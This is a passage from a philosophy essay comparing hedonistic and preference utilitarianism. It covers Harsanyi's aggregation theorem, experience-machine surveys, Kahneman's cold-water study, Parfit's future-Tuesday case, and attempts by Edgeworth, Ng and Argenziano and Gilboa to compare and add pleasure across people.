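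Greaves could fairly answer that the theorem does provide one, since it determines which outcome is better whatever we call the numbers. If we accept the three conditions, we should go by Ada's gambles. This is a real defence of Harsanyi, but the view it defends may recommend different acts from Bentham's, so it is less clear that Bentham's successors should welcome it.

### Why the sums are weighted

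Even if utility measures each person's welfare, the theorem doesn't show that everyone counts equally. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), Weymark describes Harsanyi's results as leading to "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves accepts this criticism.

Suppose one plan gives Cara a utility of 0.8 and Dan 0.2, and another gives Cara 0.3 and Dan 0.6. With equal weights, the first plan has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.9. If Dan's utility counts double, the second does, 1.5 to 1.2. Both ways of ranking the plans meet all three conditions. A ranking that gave members of a despised minority a weight of 0.01 would meet them too, because the Pareto condition excludes only weights of zero or less.

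We can state Harsanyi's theorem without weights by stretching Dan's scale until a seat counts as 2 and then adding the utilities. This changes the notation but not the unequal treatment. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If an outcome with Cara at a high level and Dan at a low one is as good as the reverse, the same rise in welfare must add the same utility for each of them. But we can apply this principle only if we can already tell when Cara and Dan are at the same level.

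Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, explains a further gap, which Sen had also noticed. Harsanyi's proof finds weights for a single given set of preferences, so if Dan changed his mind about the theatre, his weight could change too. Mongin therefore proves a version for a rule that must cover every possible set of utilities. He adds the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two options, which makes each person's weight the same for every set. The weights can still differ between people, so the utilitarian needs a separate requirement of symmetry.

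Harsanyi thought his argument supported utilitarianism even if comparisons between people had no factual basis. Anyone who meets the conditions must act as if they had made such comparisons, just as a person who bets consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities. That is true, but it is also true of someone who gives a despised minority less weight, so we still don't know which comparisons are correct.

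The theorem still has consequences that many people resist. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, an essay for people deciding where to give money, emphasises the effect of large numbers. If a million people would benefit equally from a mosquito net, and all have the same weight, then giving nets to all of them is exactly a million times as good as giving one. A donor can't treat the last thousand nets as adding almost nothing. This conclusion doesn't require an exact theory of the weights, as long as they don't shrink when more people benefit.

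### Which account of welfare gains

In 1981 the economist Paul Samuelson described Harsanyi's results as "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". But they seem to support the preference view more. Preference utilitarians need numbers for how strongly people want things, and they can get these from people's preferences between gambles, as with Ada's 0.8, without appealing to feelings.

A person's utilities reflect everything that affects her choices, so a dislike of gambling can look like a difference in how much she wants the prizes. The scale also measures what she would choose on the whole, whereas Heathwood thinks only genuine attraction bears on welfare. A person may choose a gamble from duty or habit without being attracted to it, so the method suits Harsanyi's version of the preference view better than Heathwood's.

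Applying ex ante Pareto to actual preferences is also hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's wish to exclude malice. If two outcomes differ only in that a bully's spiteful wish comes true in one of them, and nobody else minds, the principle implies that the outcome where it comes true is better. Harsanyi has to remove malicious preferences before he applies the theorem, and he can't use the theorem to decide which ones to remove.

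A hedonist can use the theorem too, by ranking gambles for each person according to the pleasure and pain they might bring. But many such rankings meet the four conditions. One orders gambles by expected pleasure, and another by the expected square root of pleasure. Only the first leads to the greatest total pleasure. So the hedonist must defend Bernoulli's hypothesis for pleasure, and show that Ada is mistaken about her own good if she takes the certain hour of headache over the coin toss. Ng (1999) argues that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the same as subjective utility apart from its arbitrary zero point. If he is right, Harsanyi's sum is also the hedonist's sum. The natural argument for his view is that an equally intense hour of pain is equally bad whenever it comes. But someone who is cautious about pain will deny that this settles how they should gamble.

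The theorem doesn't settle what is good for Ada. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian can both accept all three conditions and still give her friend opposite advice.

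## Cases in which feeling and wanting come apart

A hedonist and a preference utilitarian can both accept Harsanyi's conditions, so they often look to particular cases to settle their disagreement. The useful cases are those in which a person would feel better with one option but wants the other. Ada's case is one example. Nozick's experience machine is far better known, and researchers have presented it to hundreds of people.

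### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you want by stimulating your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his 1989 version adds that you won't remember plugging in, so knowing where the experiences come from won't spoil them. Other people can plug in too, so you don't have to stay out to help them.

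Weijers and Nicholls (2018) state the main premises of the argument against hedonism. With the steps that usually follow, it runs roughly like this:

1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to a life in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself.
3. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
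4. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people.

Step 3 treats what people want as evidence of what is good for them. Mill did the same in his proof, so a hedonist who relies on Mill can't easily object to this step. The argument also counts against any preference theory on which a want is satisfied whenever the person believes it is.

The ordinary preference view seems to avoid the experience machine objection for most people, because they want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that want. But it implies that the machine would be good for the minority who would like to plug in. Anyone who thinks life in the machine is bad for whoever lives it will find this as hard to accept as what hedonism implies. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the usual assumption that the objection is a problem only for hedonists.

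### Changing the machine

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the case to 79 first-year students, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the description, such as a worry that the machine would not work properly. Others mentioned people who depended on them. Philosophers don't seem to follow the instructions much better. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr gives evidence that their training doesn't protect them from such errors. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people. One of the philosophers explained the choice by saying, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

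According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine. They could stay or return to reality. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to return. The figure was 13 per cent among those told that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, real or not. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an irrational preference for the way things already are.

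We can learn little about this bias from the prison result, since anyone who cares about pleasure has a good reason to avoid prison. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia quotes only that figure for the effect of reversing the choice. The other two results are more interesting, but only about 24 students answered each version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. In another version, De Brigard stressed that real life would be nothing like the life participants knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

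De Brigard's cases make the machine the status quo, so they don't remove status quo bias. Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. In his version, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good. Weijers asked roughly 80 students which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring everybody else, and about 55 per cent chose the machine.

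Status quo bias may not account for the whole change from 16 per cent in Nozick's case to 55 per cent in Boris's, because Weijers also moved the choice to a stranger and removed several distractions. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributes about 12 of the 40 points to neutralising the status quo. An earlier run in 2011 found 60 per cent in favour of the machine when the stranger's life was evenly split and 48 per cent when it wasn't. But even 12 points may be too many, because the difference in the later experiment was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large nearly half the time.

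Smith explained De Brigard's results differently. Someone who leaves the machine loses all the relationships they thought they had and must start again, and it isn't irrational to want to keep what one values. Weijers surveyed American adults online to test how much relationships matter. Of 140 people offered a machine for themselves, 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them thought they should accept. He infers that people matter more to us than reality does. However, the people one would meet in the machine are only simulations. Real life without family or friends is also less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect the same increase. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may influence these choices too.

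Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a pill that changes how you feel without changing what you perceive, so you can take it and still live among real people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. We would expect this difference if many people value contact with reality, though people may also find pills less alarming than electrodes. Nearly half refused even the pill, perhaps because they want their feelings to suit their circumstances.

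### Lives that feel the same

Hedonism implies that Boris should choose the machine, because it would be more enjoyable. In the version of the case designed to be fairest to hedonism, 45 per cent of people still disagreed. Those who agreed weren't necessarily hedonists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that they may think contact with reality is good for Boris but that the machine's extra pleasure outweighs it. Suppose contact with reality is worth 3, and the machine offers 10 units of pleasure while real life offers 4. The machine is then better, because real life totals only 7. If both lives contained 4 units of pleasure, real life would be better by 7 to 4.

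Rowland tested this by rewriting the case so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Status quo bias can't explain this result, since Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half outside it.

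Shelly Kagan used the same kind of comparison without a machine. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version of the story he is right, and in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain. The argument needs only two premises:

1. If hedonism is true, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the person who lives them.
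2. The deceived businessman's life feels exactly the same as the other but is worse for him.

It follows that hedonism is false. While Ada's partner was alive, she was in the same position as the businessman, so anyone who thinks her partner's deception made her life worse even before she suspected it already accepts something like premise 2.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that morality distorts our judgement: because the undeceived life contributes more to the world, we wrongly conclude that it is better for the person. That is plausible for a scientist who only seems to make discoveries, but less so for the businessman, who may do equally good work whether or not he is deceived. Even in his case, though, we may still be reacting to how badly his family behaves.

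Another reply is that even a hedonist should choose the real life if they have some doubt about hedonism. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that reality matters too, loses no pleasure by choosing it. Rowland gave people no way to answer that the lives were equally good, so the result could overstate how many reject hedonism. But Rowland also asked for reasons. Most people wrote that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose, so few of them seem to have been hedonists choosing reality as a precaution.

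All these cases concern one person's good. A hedonistic utilitarian might refuse Nozick's machine for moral reasons, because someone who stayed outside could make other people happy. Kelly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces constant, intense pleasure and nothing else. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, a question about everybody may prompt moral judgements instead of judgements about welfare. This is less of a problem if the question is used to test hedonistic utilitarianism, which is a moral theory. However, some students may have pictured the pleasure as boring or disgusting.

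### Cold water

People's choices can also count against the preference view. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15°C, which still hurt but usually hurt less. Half the students had the longer trial first. The experimenters told the students at the start to expect three trials, and after the first two let them choose which one to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one. In a second experiment, where students did not have to report their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer one.

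The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus some more. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) find it as compelling as logic that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse. But in several experiments, people's later judgements roughly matched the average of the worst and last moments and depended little on duration. Suppose the discomfort is 8 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6 over the next half minute. If we multiply intensity by minutes, as Bentham would, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 8 + 3.5 = 11.5. If we average the worst and last moments, the short trial scores 8 and the long one only 7. The students who felt the pain ease chose the long trial by 17 to 4, while those who felt little or no change split almost evenly.

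Kahneman and others later named the three quantities that this experiment separates, all of which economists had often called "utility". Experienced utility is how good or bad each moment feels, added up over time. Remembered utility is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. Decision utility is the weight a person gives to an outcome when choosing.

Hedonists care about experienced utility, so they will say most of the students chose the worse option. They must also count the pleasure or pain of remembering, but a slightly nicer memory of cold water is unlikely to be worth another 30 seconds in it. Kahneman and colleagues agree that the choice was a mistake. They note that nobody mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and they doubt that students offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water.

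A preference utilitarian who counts actual choices has to say that the longer trial was better for these students. One who counts idealised preferences can avoid this conclusion, because most of the students wrongly believed that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, and correcting that belief might well reverse their choice. The experiment is therefore a strong objection to measuring welfare by choice, but a weaker objection to the preference view itself.

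It is hard to decide what counts as being informed. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that the patient remembers it less badly. Patients who heard this described beforehand would probably refuse, but patients who had been through both procedures would generally choose to repeat the longer one. If the aim is to avoid pain, the experienced patients choose wrongly, even though we usually think that experience informs people better than a description does. Mill relied on this view when he let those who knew two pleasures well decide which was higher. Favouring the patients who rely on the description, because they add up the pain correctly, assumes that people ought to want the smaller total.

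### Future Tuesdays

Unlike the students, the man Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes no factual mistake. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he knows how much each will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it.

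If the Tuesday operation would cause 10 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 2, the hedonist will tell the man to choose Wednesday. Harsanyi counts a person's present preferences, corrected for errors of fact and logic, and on the Sunday before, the man's preferences seem to favour Tuesday. Harsanyi could call the man's indifference irrational because it is arbitrary. Most of us would agree, but the man could be consistent, so the objection judges his wants by a standard that doesn't come from what he wants or from the facts.

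Hare's rule, which counts only what people want for the time at which they want it, does better. The man's desire for the pain to stop would have a strength of 10 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday, so by this rule the Wednesday operation is better for him. But the rule also excludes the parent's wish that her children prosper after her death. If we instead add up everything he wants over time, the answer depends on how long he has preferred Tuesday. Suppose he has preferred it with strength 2 on each of the ten days before the operation. Choosing Wednesday would then frustrate wants with a total strength of 20 + 2 = 22, while choosing Tuesday would frustrate wants with a strength of 10.

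Parfit thought the man obviously has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, whatever he wants now. Street, who thinks value depends on our attitudes, defends him by arguing that he seems less absurd once we imagine his psychology in detail. Few people can clearly imagine such a person, so the case probably deserves less weight than the cold water case. Still, it is hard to believe that the agony won't be bad for him just because it falls on a Tuesday.

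### Choosing what will make one happiest

These cases are unusual. Tomasik guessed that his own self-regarding preferences agreed with his happiness about 90 per cent of the time. For a broader estimate, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of American adults, 2,699 people in all. One question described two similar jobs, one paying $80,000 and allowing seven and a half hours of sleep a night, the other paying $140,000 and allowing only six. People said which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier, or more satisfied with life.

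On average, the option people expected to make them happier matched the one they said they would choose 83 per cent of the time. The mismatches were systematic. In every question that involved money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. In Denver, 12 per cent of people expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. When the students chose between a career they found interesting and a more practical one, 38 per cent of their answers conflicted, compared with 5 per cent for an apple and an orange.

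Part of the gap came from asking the same person both questions. When different people answered each one, the average gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 7. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also mattered. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they might regret one.

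The 83 per cent gives hedonists some support, but both theories predict agreement in most ordinary choices. The remaining 17 per cent is more useful for comparing the theories, though it is ambiguous. Many students explained that they were giving up some of their own happiness for their family or friends, which a hedonist can describe as a sacrifice. Others mentioned long-term success, which may be a real exception to hedonism or just a poor way of pursuing happiness. The survey also measured what people expected to feel and thought they would choose, not what they later felt or did.

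### From answers to welfare

In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) used more than a million choices by 3,358 people to estimate the importance of 126 aspects of life. Their results support the importance of family relationships and basic security. If people's priorities depend partly on what they already have, these rankings may partly reflect respondents' circumstances.

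We have reason to trust an answer less if it is unstable, but a stable answer can still be false. People might consistently choose reality because they care about something besides their own welfare, as parents do when they give up sleep for a child. They might also share a mistake, and hedonists have evolutionary and psychological explanations of why so many people would make it.

Hedonists and preference theorists also disagree about what people's answers are evidence of. If a person's good is getting what she would want when fully informed, a careful survey of informed wants comes close to measuring her good directly. For a hedonist, the same survey is at best an indirect guide to what will please her. Even if everyone who understood Boris's choice picked the real life for him, a hedonist could still think it no better for him than the machine. But the hedonist would then need a reason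 to trust people when they say pain is bad for them but not when they say deception is bad for them.

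## Comparing and adding pleasure across people

Even if hedonists are right about what makes a life go well, they can't tell which act yields the most pleasure unless they can add one person's pleasure to another's. To add them, they need a zero point, a unit of pleasure that stays the same size throughout a person's life, and a reason to think the unit is the same size for everyone.

The zero point is a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Ada's friend doesn't need one, since speaking won't change who exists or for how long. But if a treatment would give a patient an extra year of life, we need to know whether that year would be above zero. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), Ng says he has no difficulty telling whether his own welfare is positive, zero or negative, and is sure that other people can tell too. That seems right in simple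 cases. Telling is harder for a runner who is enjoying a race while her legs hurt. She is at zero only if the pleasure and the pain are equally strong, so she needs a common unit for both to know whether she is above or below it.

### Adding up one person's pleasure

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that records a person's level of pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The amount of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line:

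H = ∫ p(t) dt

Here p(t) is the level of pleasure at time t, and it is negative when the person feels bad. Someone who spends an hour at level 4 and then two hours at level −1 has a total of 4 − 2 = 2.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, work out what this way of adding assumes. They start with three conditions:

- Adding a neutral period to an experience makes it neither better nor worse.
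- More pleasure at any moment never makes the whole experience worse.
- Replacing part of an experience with something better improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that, given these conditions, we can assign a value to each level of pleasure so that one experience is better than another exactly when its value, added up over time, is greater. But the value need not equal the level. Compare an hour at level 4 with three hours at level 2. If value equals level, the longer experience wins by 6 to 4. If value is the square of the level, the shorter one wins by 16 to 12. They get Edgeworth's area only by adding the condition that the better of two experiences stays better if we raise the level of both by the same amount for the same length of time. This in effect assumes that the levels already form a cardinal scale.

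On either version, the order of the moments makes no difference. A walk may be less enjoyable after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that the level recorded for the walk should already reflect the effects of whatever came before. This deals with every case in which the order changes how things feel. It doesn't answer someone who thinks a life that improves is better than one that declines even if the two contain exactly the same moments, but a hedonist has little reason to think so.

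They also assume that the scale means the same thing at different times, and they concede that this probably fails when we compare a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Edgeworth used difficulties of this kind against Jevons, who thought we could measure our own pleasures but not compare them with other people's. Edgeworth saw as many difficulties in measuring our own pleasures as in comparing them with other people's. He granted that we are less certain about other people, but thought we could make up for this by averaging over many of them.

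This isn't quite enough. I can remember yesterday's headache and compare it with today's, but nobody has felt both Cara's headache and Dan's. Although averaging removes random errors, it wouldn't reveal that everyone in one group feels things twice as strongly as everyone in another.

### Edgeworth's unit

Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Psychologists usually set this threshold at the change a person identifies correctly 75 per cent of the time. Edgeworth held that one such step of pleasure, lasting one unit of time, counts the same whoever feels it.

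Suppose a theatre has one spare cushion, which would raise Cara's pleasure by four noticeable steps and Dan's by six. If either would use it for the whole play, it should go to Dan. If Dan had to leave after one hour and Cara would stay for two, it should go to Cara, because 4 × 2 is more than 6 × 1. If there were several people on each side, we would add up each side's results.

Edgeworth called the equality of these steps "a first principle incapable of proof". He compared it to the rule in probability theory of treating cases as equally likely when we see no relevant difference between them. Later economists tried to derive the equality from conditions that non-utilitarians might accept.

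### Ng's weak majorities

Yew-Kwang Ng published the first such derivation in 1975. Ng and Singer (1981) presented it to philosophers in *An Argument for Utilitarianism*. The main premise is the weak majority preference principle, under which outcome x is better than outcome y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. A person doesn't count as having a preference if the difference is too small for them to notice.

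Let one unit be the most that a person's pleasure can change without the person noticing. Suppose that Ada and Ben each gain slightly more than one unit, while Cara and Dan each lose slightly less than one unit. Half of them prefer the change and nobody prefers things as they were, so the change is an improvement. If Ada and Ben instead gain slightly less than one unit while Cara and Dan lose slightly more, the change makes things worse. Ng assumes that the goodness of an outcome doesn't jump when someone's pleasure changes by a tiny amount. So if each gain and loss is one unit, the outcome must be exactly as good as before.

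We can then make a second exchange, in which Ada and Cara gain a unit while Ben and Dan lose one.

| | Ada | Ben | Cara | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| After the first exchange | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 40 |
| After the second exchange | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 40 |

Ben and Cara have as much pleasure as they started with. Ada has gained two units and Dan has lost two, and neither exchange made the outcome better or worse. The same reasoning works for any two people and any starting point, so two units count equally whoever has them. With some technical conditions to handle smaller amounts, Ng concludes that the goodness of an outcome is the unweighted sum of everyone's pleasure, measured in these units.

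The principle seems modest because nobody notices a loss, but we can repeat the exchanges until Ada is at 70 and Dan is at −50. Someone who gives priority to the badly off will say that, by then, a loss just too small for Dan to notice outweighs a gain just large enough for Ada to notice. That person must reject the principle, though they probably didn't expect to when they first read it. In *The Utilitarian Criterion, Finite Sensibility, and the Weak majority Preference Principle*, Svensson (1985) found that if we replace Ng's premise with others of the same kind, only very special choices single out the utilitarian sum. Svensson also found that the result requires people's underlying preferences to be cardinal, though limited powers of discrimination do supply an approximately cardinal scale.

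### Weights from what people choose

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same sum by another route. They start with an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with no sugar and a cup with one grain, or between one grain and two. A person who likes sweet coffee is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next, but clearly prefers a cup with a thousand grains to a cup with none. So indifference isn't transitive. Luce represented such a person by a utility function u and a threshold δ, where the person prefers x to y exactly when

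u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Counting the thresholds between two options gives us a nearly cardinal scale without any gambles. Argenziano and Gilboa then add one condition, which they call Consistency. When only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change if and only if that person does.

It is surprising that this leads to a sum, but the reason is simple. Society has a threshold too. If Cara's pleasure rises by one threshold, Consistency requires the social total to rise by exactly one social threshold, however well off Cara and the others already are. The same is true of Dan. So the total has to go up by one for each step that anyone takes:

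W = u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ

Suppose the cushion adds 20 to Cara's utility and her threshold is 5, while it adds 12 to Dan's and his threshold is 2. Cara gains 20/5 = 4 steps and Dan gains 12/2 = 6, so Dan has the stronger claim even though his gain in utility is smaller. The theorem establishes the formula only for outcomes that are a whole number of steps apart. For other outcomes, it shows only that the total rises when anyone's utility rises.

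Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism, whereas Ng calls his unweighted. Ng later pointed out that the two agree in substance, because he sets everyone's threshold at one before adding, while Argenziano and Gilboa divide by each person's threshold as they add.

Consistency requires society to welcome a change that makes Cara noticeably better off and affects nobody else, which is hard to dispute. It also requires society to be indifferent whenever Cara is, and the equal weights come from this second requirement. Without it, many other rules would be possible, including some that aren't sums. Someone especially concerned about the badly off could accept the first requirement and reject the second, arguing that society should care about a change in a destitute person's life even if that person can't detect it. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency implicitly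 treats one person's step as equal to another's.

They consider it more acceptable than Ng's principle, which approves of taking a cent from one person, who won't notice, to benefit another who will. They think this feels like deception. Ng replies that any rule that maximises the sum, including theirs, will sometimes favour such a transfer. He adds that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing except their own private goods. If Dan envies Cara or breathes the smoke from her cigarettes, a change in what she consumes affects him even though his own goods stay the same. We could avoid this problem by holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their goods, but then we could no longer rely only on what people buy.

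The main attraction of their approach is that we can, in principle, learn people's thresholds from their choices. Ng notes that ordinary market data are rarely detailed enough, so we would usually need experiments. Hedonists face a further problem, because someone may choose the sweeter cup from habit or for show. The steps measure pleasure only if people's choices follow their pleasure, and the cold-water experiment gives us some reason to doubt that they do.

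### Chains of small changes

When people can't detect small changes, a plausible rule for approving them can lead back to the starting point. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara would each notice a gain of two cents but not a loss of one, and that society approves any change in which someone notices a gain and nobody notices a loss. Society will then approve a plan that gives Ada two cents and takes one each from Ben and Cara, leaving them at (2, −1, −1). A similar plan benefiting Ben takes them to (1, 1, −2), and one benefiting Cara returns them to (0, 0, 0), where they started, even though each change was supposedly an improvement.

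Ng's principle doesn't lead to this circle. With three people, a change satisfies it only if somebody notices a gain and at least one of the others doesn't lose at all. Consistency also avoids the circle, because it covers only changes to one person's goods.

Critics object that Ng's argument chains together equally good outcomes, which we can't do if indifference isn't transitive. Ng and Singer (1990), in *An argument for utilitarianism*, answer that the people in the example may be unable to tell two outcomes apart, but that the outcomes are exactly equal in social value. This is a good reply to someone who already accepts the weak majority principle and the assumption that value doesn't jump, since the exact equality follows from those. Argenziano and Gilboa instead let society's indifference be intransitive too. On their account, society can be indifferent between two outcomes with slightly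 different totals, just as a person can be indifferent between two cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar.

### Whether the steps are equal

Neither derivation explains why a noticeable step should contain the same amount of pleasure in every person. Edgeworth did argue that one person's steps are equal, though he admitted that his argument was no proof. Suppose someone preferred one just noticeable increase to another. The preferred increase must be noticeably more pleasant, so it must contain at least two noticeable increases, which contradicts the assumption that it was only just noticeable. At most, this shows that one person's steps don't differ noticeably from each other. It doesn't apply to two people, because nobody can feel both Cara's step and Dan's and prefer one of them.

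Some differences in pleasure are presumably too small to notice, as some differences in taste are. In the coffee example, if each cup tasted exactly like the next, the first would taste exactly like the last. This counts against a hedonist who might say that pleasure is something we feel, so a difference nobody can feel isn't a difference in pleasure. If that were right, noticeable steps would be the smallest amounts of pleasure, and we could simply count them. But if some differences in pleasure are too small to notice, the amount of pleasure in a noticeable step may vary from person to person.

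Suppose Dan can distinguish twenty levels of toothache and Cara only ten. If we measure pain by counting these levels, the worst toothache is twice as bad for him as for her. But he may feel the same amount of pain as she does and be better at telling pains apart, just as a ruler marked in millimetres divides the same table into more units than one marked in centimetres. We can't tell from the count whether this is so or whether he does feel more pain.

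The result may also depend on how reliably we require people to detect a change. Suppose the cushion adds 12 to Cara's utility and 12 to Dan's. If they must detect a change 75 per cent of the time, Cara's threshold is 2 and Dan's is 3, so she gains six steps and he gains four. If they must detect it 90 per cent of the time, Cara's threshold might be 6 and Dan's 5, so she would gain two steps and he would gain 2.4. Nothing about pleasure favours 75 per cent over 90. The choice wouldn't affect their relative gains if everyone's threshold grew in the same proportion as we raised the standard, but that is a further assumption about human psychology.

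On this view, people who discriminate more finely do count for more, in that a good goes to whoever gains more steps from it. Argenziano and Gilboa think this is usually what we want. A disabled driver may notice every hundred metres between the car park and the door, while other drivers hardly notice the walk, which is a reason to reserve the nearest space for the disabled driver. A poor person notices a dollar that a rich person wouldn't. They admit that other cases look outrageous. Given one fine bottle of wine and one ordinary one, the connoisseur gets the fine bottle, but may have learned to appreciate such wine only because they could afford to drink it.

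They answer by counting steps over a longer period. If the other person would learn to enjoy good wine by drinking it, sharing it now may produce more steps later. This answers the complaint when people can learn, but it implies that someone who can't will go on getting the ordinary bottle.

Edgeworth accepted such conclusions. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he argued that people who get more pleasure from the same means should have more than an equal share. He later compared this to giving more fuel to more efficient engines. He did not think the poorest would lose much, since no refined pleasure could make up for extreme deprivation. He also thought that in a famine even people with unequal capacities for pleasure should get equal shares. Taken to its extreme, the same reasoning implies that everyone else should sacrifice themselves for Nozick's utility monster, because its enjoyment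 is so great.

### Asking people how happy they are

Surveys usually ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 instead of counting noticeable steps. We can add up the answers only if a one-point change represents the same change in happiness for everyone. Suppose a policy raises Cara from 3 to 5 and lowers Dan from 8 to 7. The total rating rises by one. But if each one-point rise represents twice as much happiness as the one below it, and the rise from 3 to 4 is worth 1, then Cara gains 1 + 2 = 3 and Dan loses 16.

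Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, says researchers often dismiss such worries by saying that individual differences will cancel out in a large sample. He objects that a larger sample won't help if everyone uses the scale in the doubling way, and that people in one culture may use it differently from people in another. He cites Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, who argue that several of the best-known findings about happiness could be reversed if we made different assumptions about how people report it. Plant thinks we have good reason to reject the assumptions they need.

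Plant himself is more hopeful. He argues that people who answer a survey want to be understood, so each person tries to use the scale as they expect everyone else to. He compares them to two strangers who must meet in New York but can't communicate. When Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would go, the most common answer was Grand Central Station at noon. For happiness, Plant expects people to settle on a scale with equal steps whose ends are the lowest and highest levels that anyone reaches in practice. If they do, we can compare both levels of happiness and changes in happiness across people, though a utilitarian adding gains and losses for a fixed group of people needs only the changes.

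Plant judges that the limited existing evidence broadly supports this. He notes that people skip questions about their happiness roughly as rarely as questions about whether they are married, and that reported happiness varies with income and relationships in regular ways. These findings count against the idea that people choose numbers arbitrarily, but they are weaker evidence that the steps are equal. If richer people are happier, and happier people choose higher numbers, then income and reported happiness will rise together even on a scale where each step is twice as large as the one before.

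Ng also developed a measure of happiness that counts noticeable steps instead of relying on how people interpret a scale, though he accepts that it needs to be more reliable. The measure avoids Plant's problem, but only by assuming that everyone's steps are equal.

### Reading pleasure from the brain

Some economists, following Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, held that nobody can see into another person's mind and that comparisons of pleasure between people are therefore value judgements. Ng thinks this makes sense only if minds are souls. He thinks evolution and experiments on split-brain patients strongly suggest that minds depend entirely on brains. If so, how much pleasure two people feel depends on physical facts that we could in principle compare.

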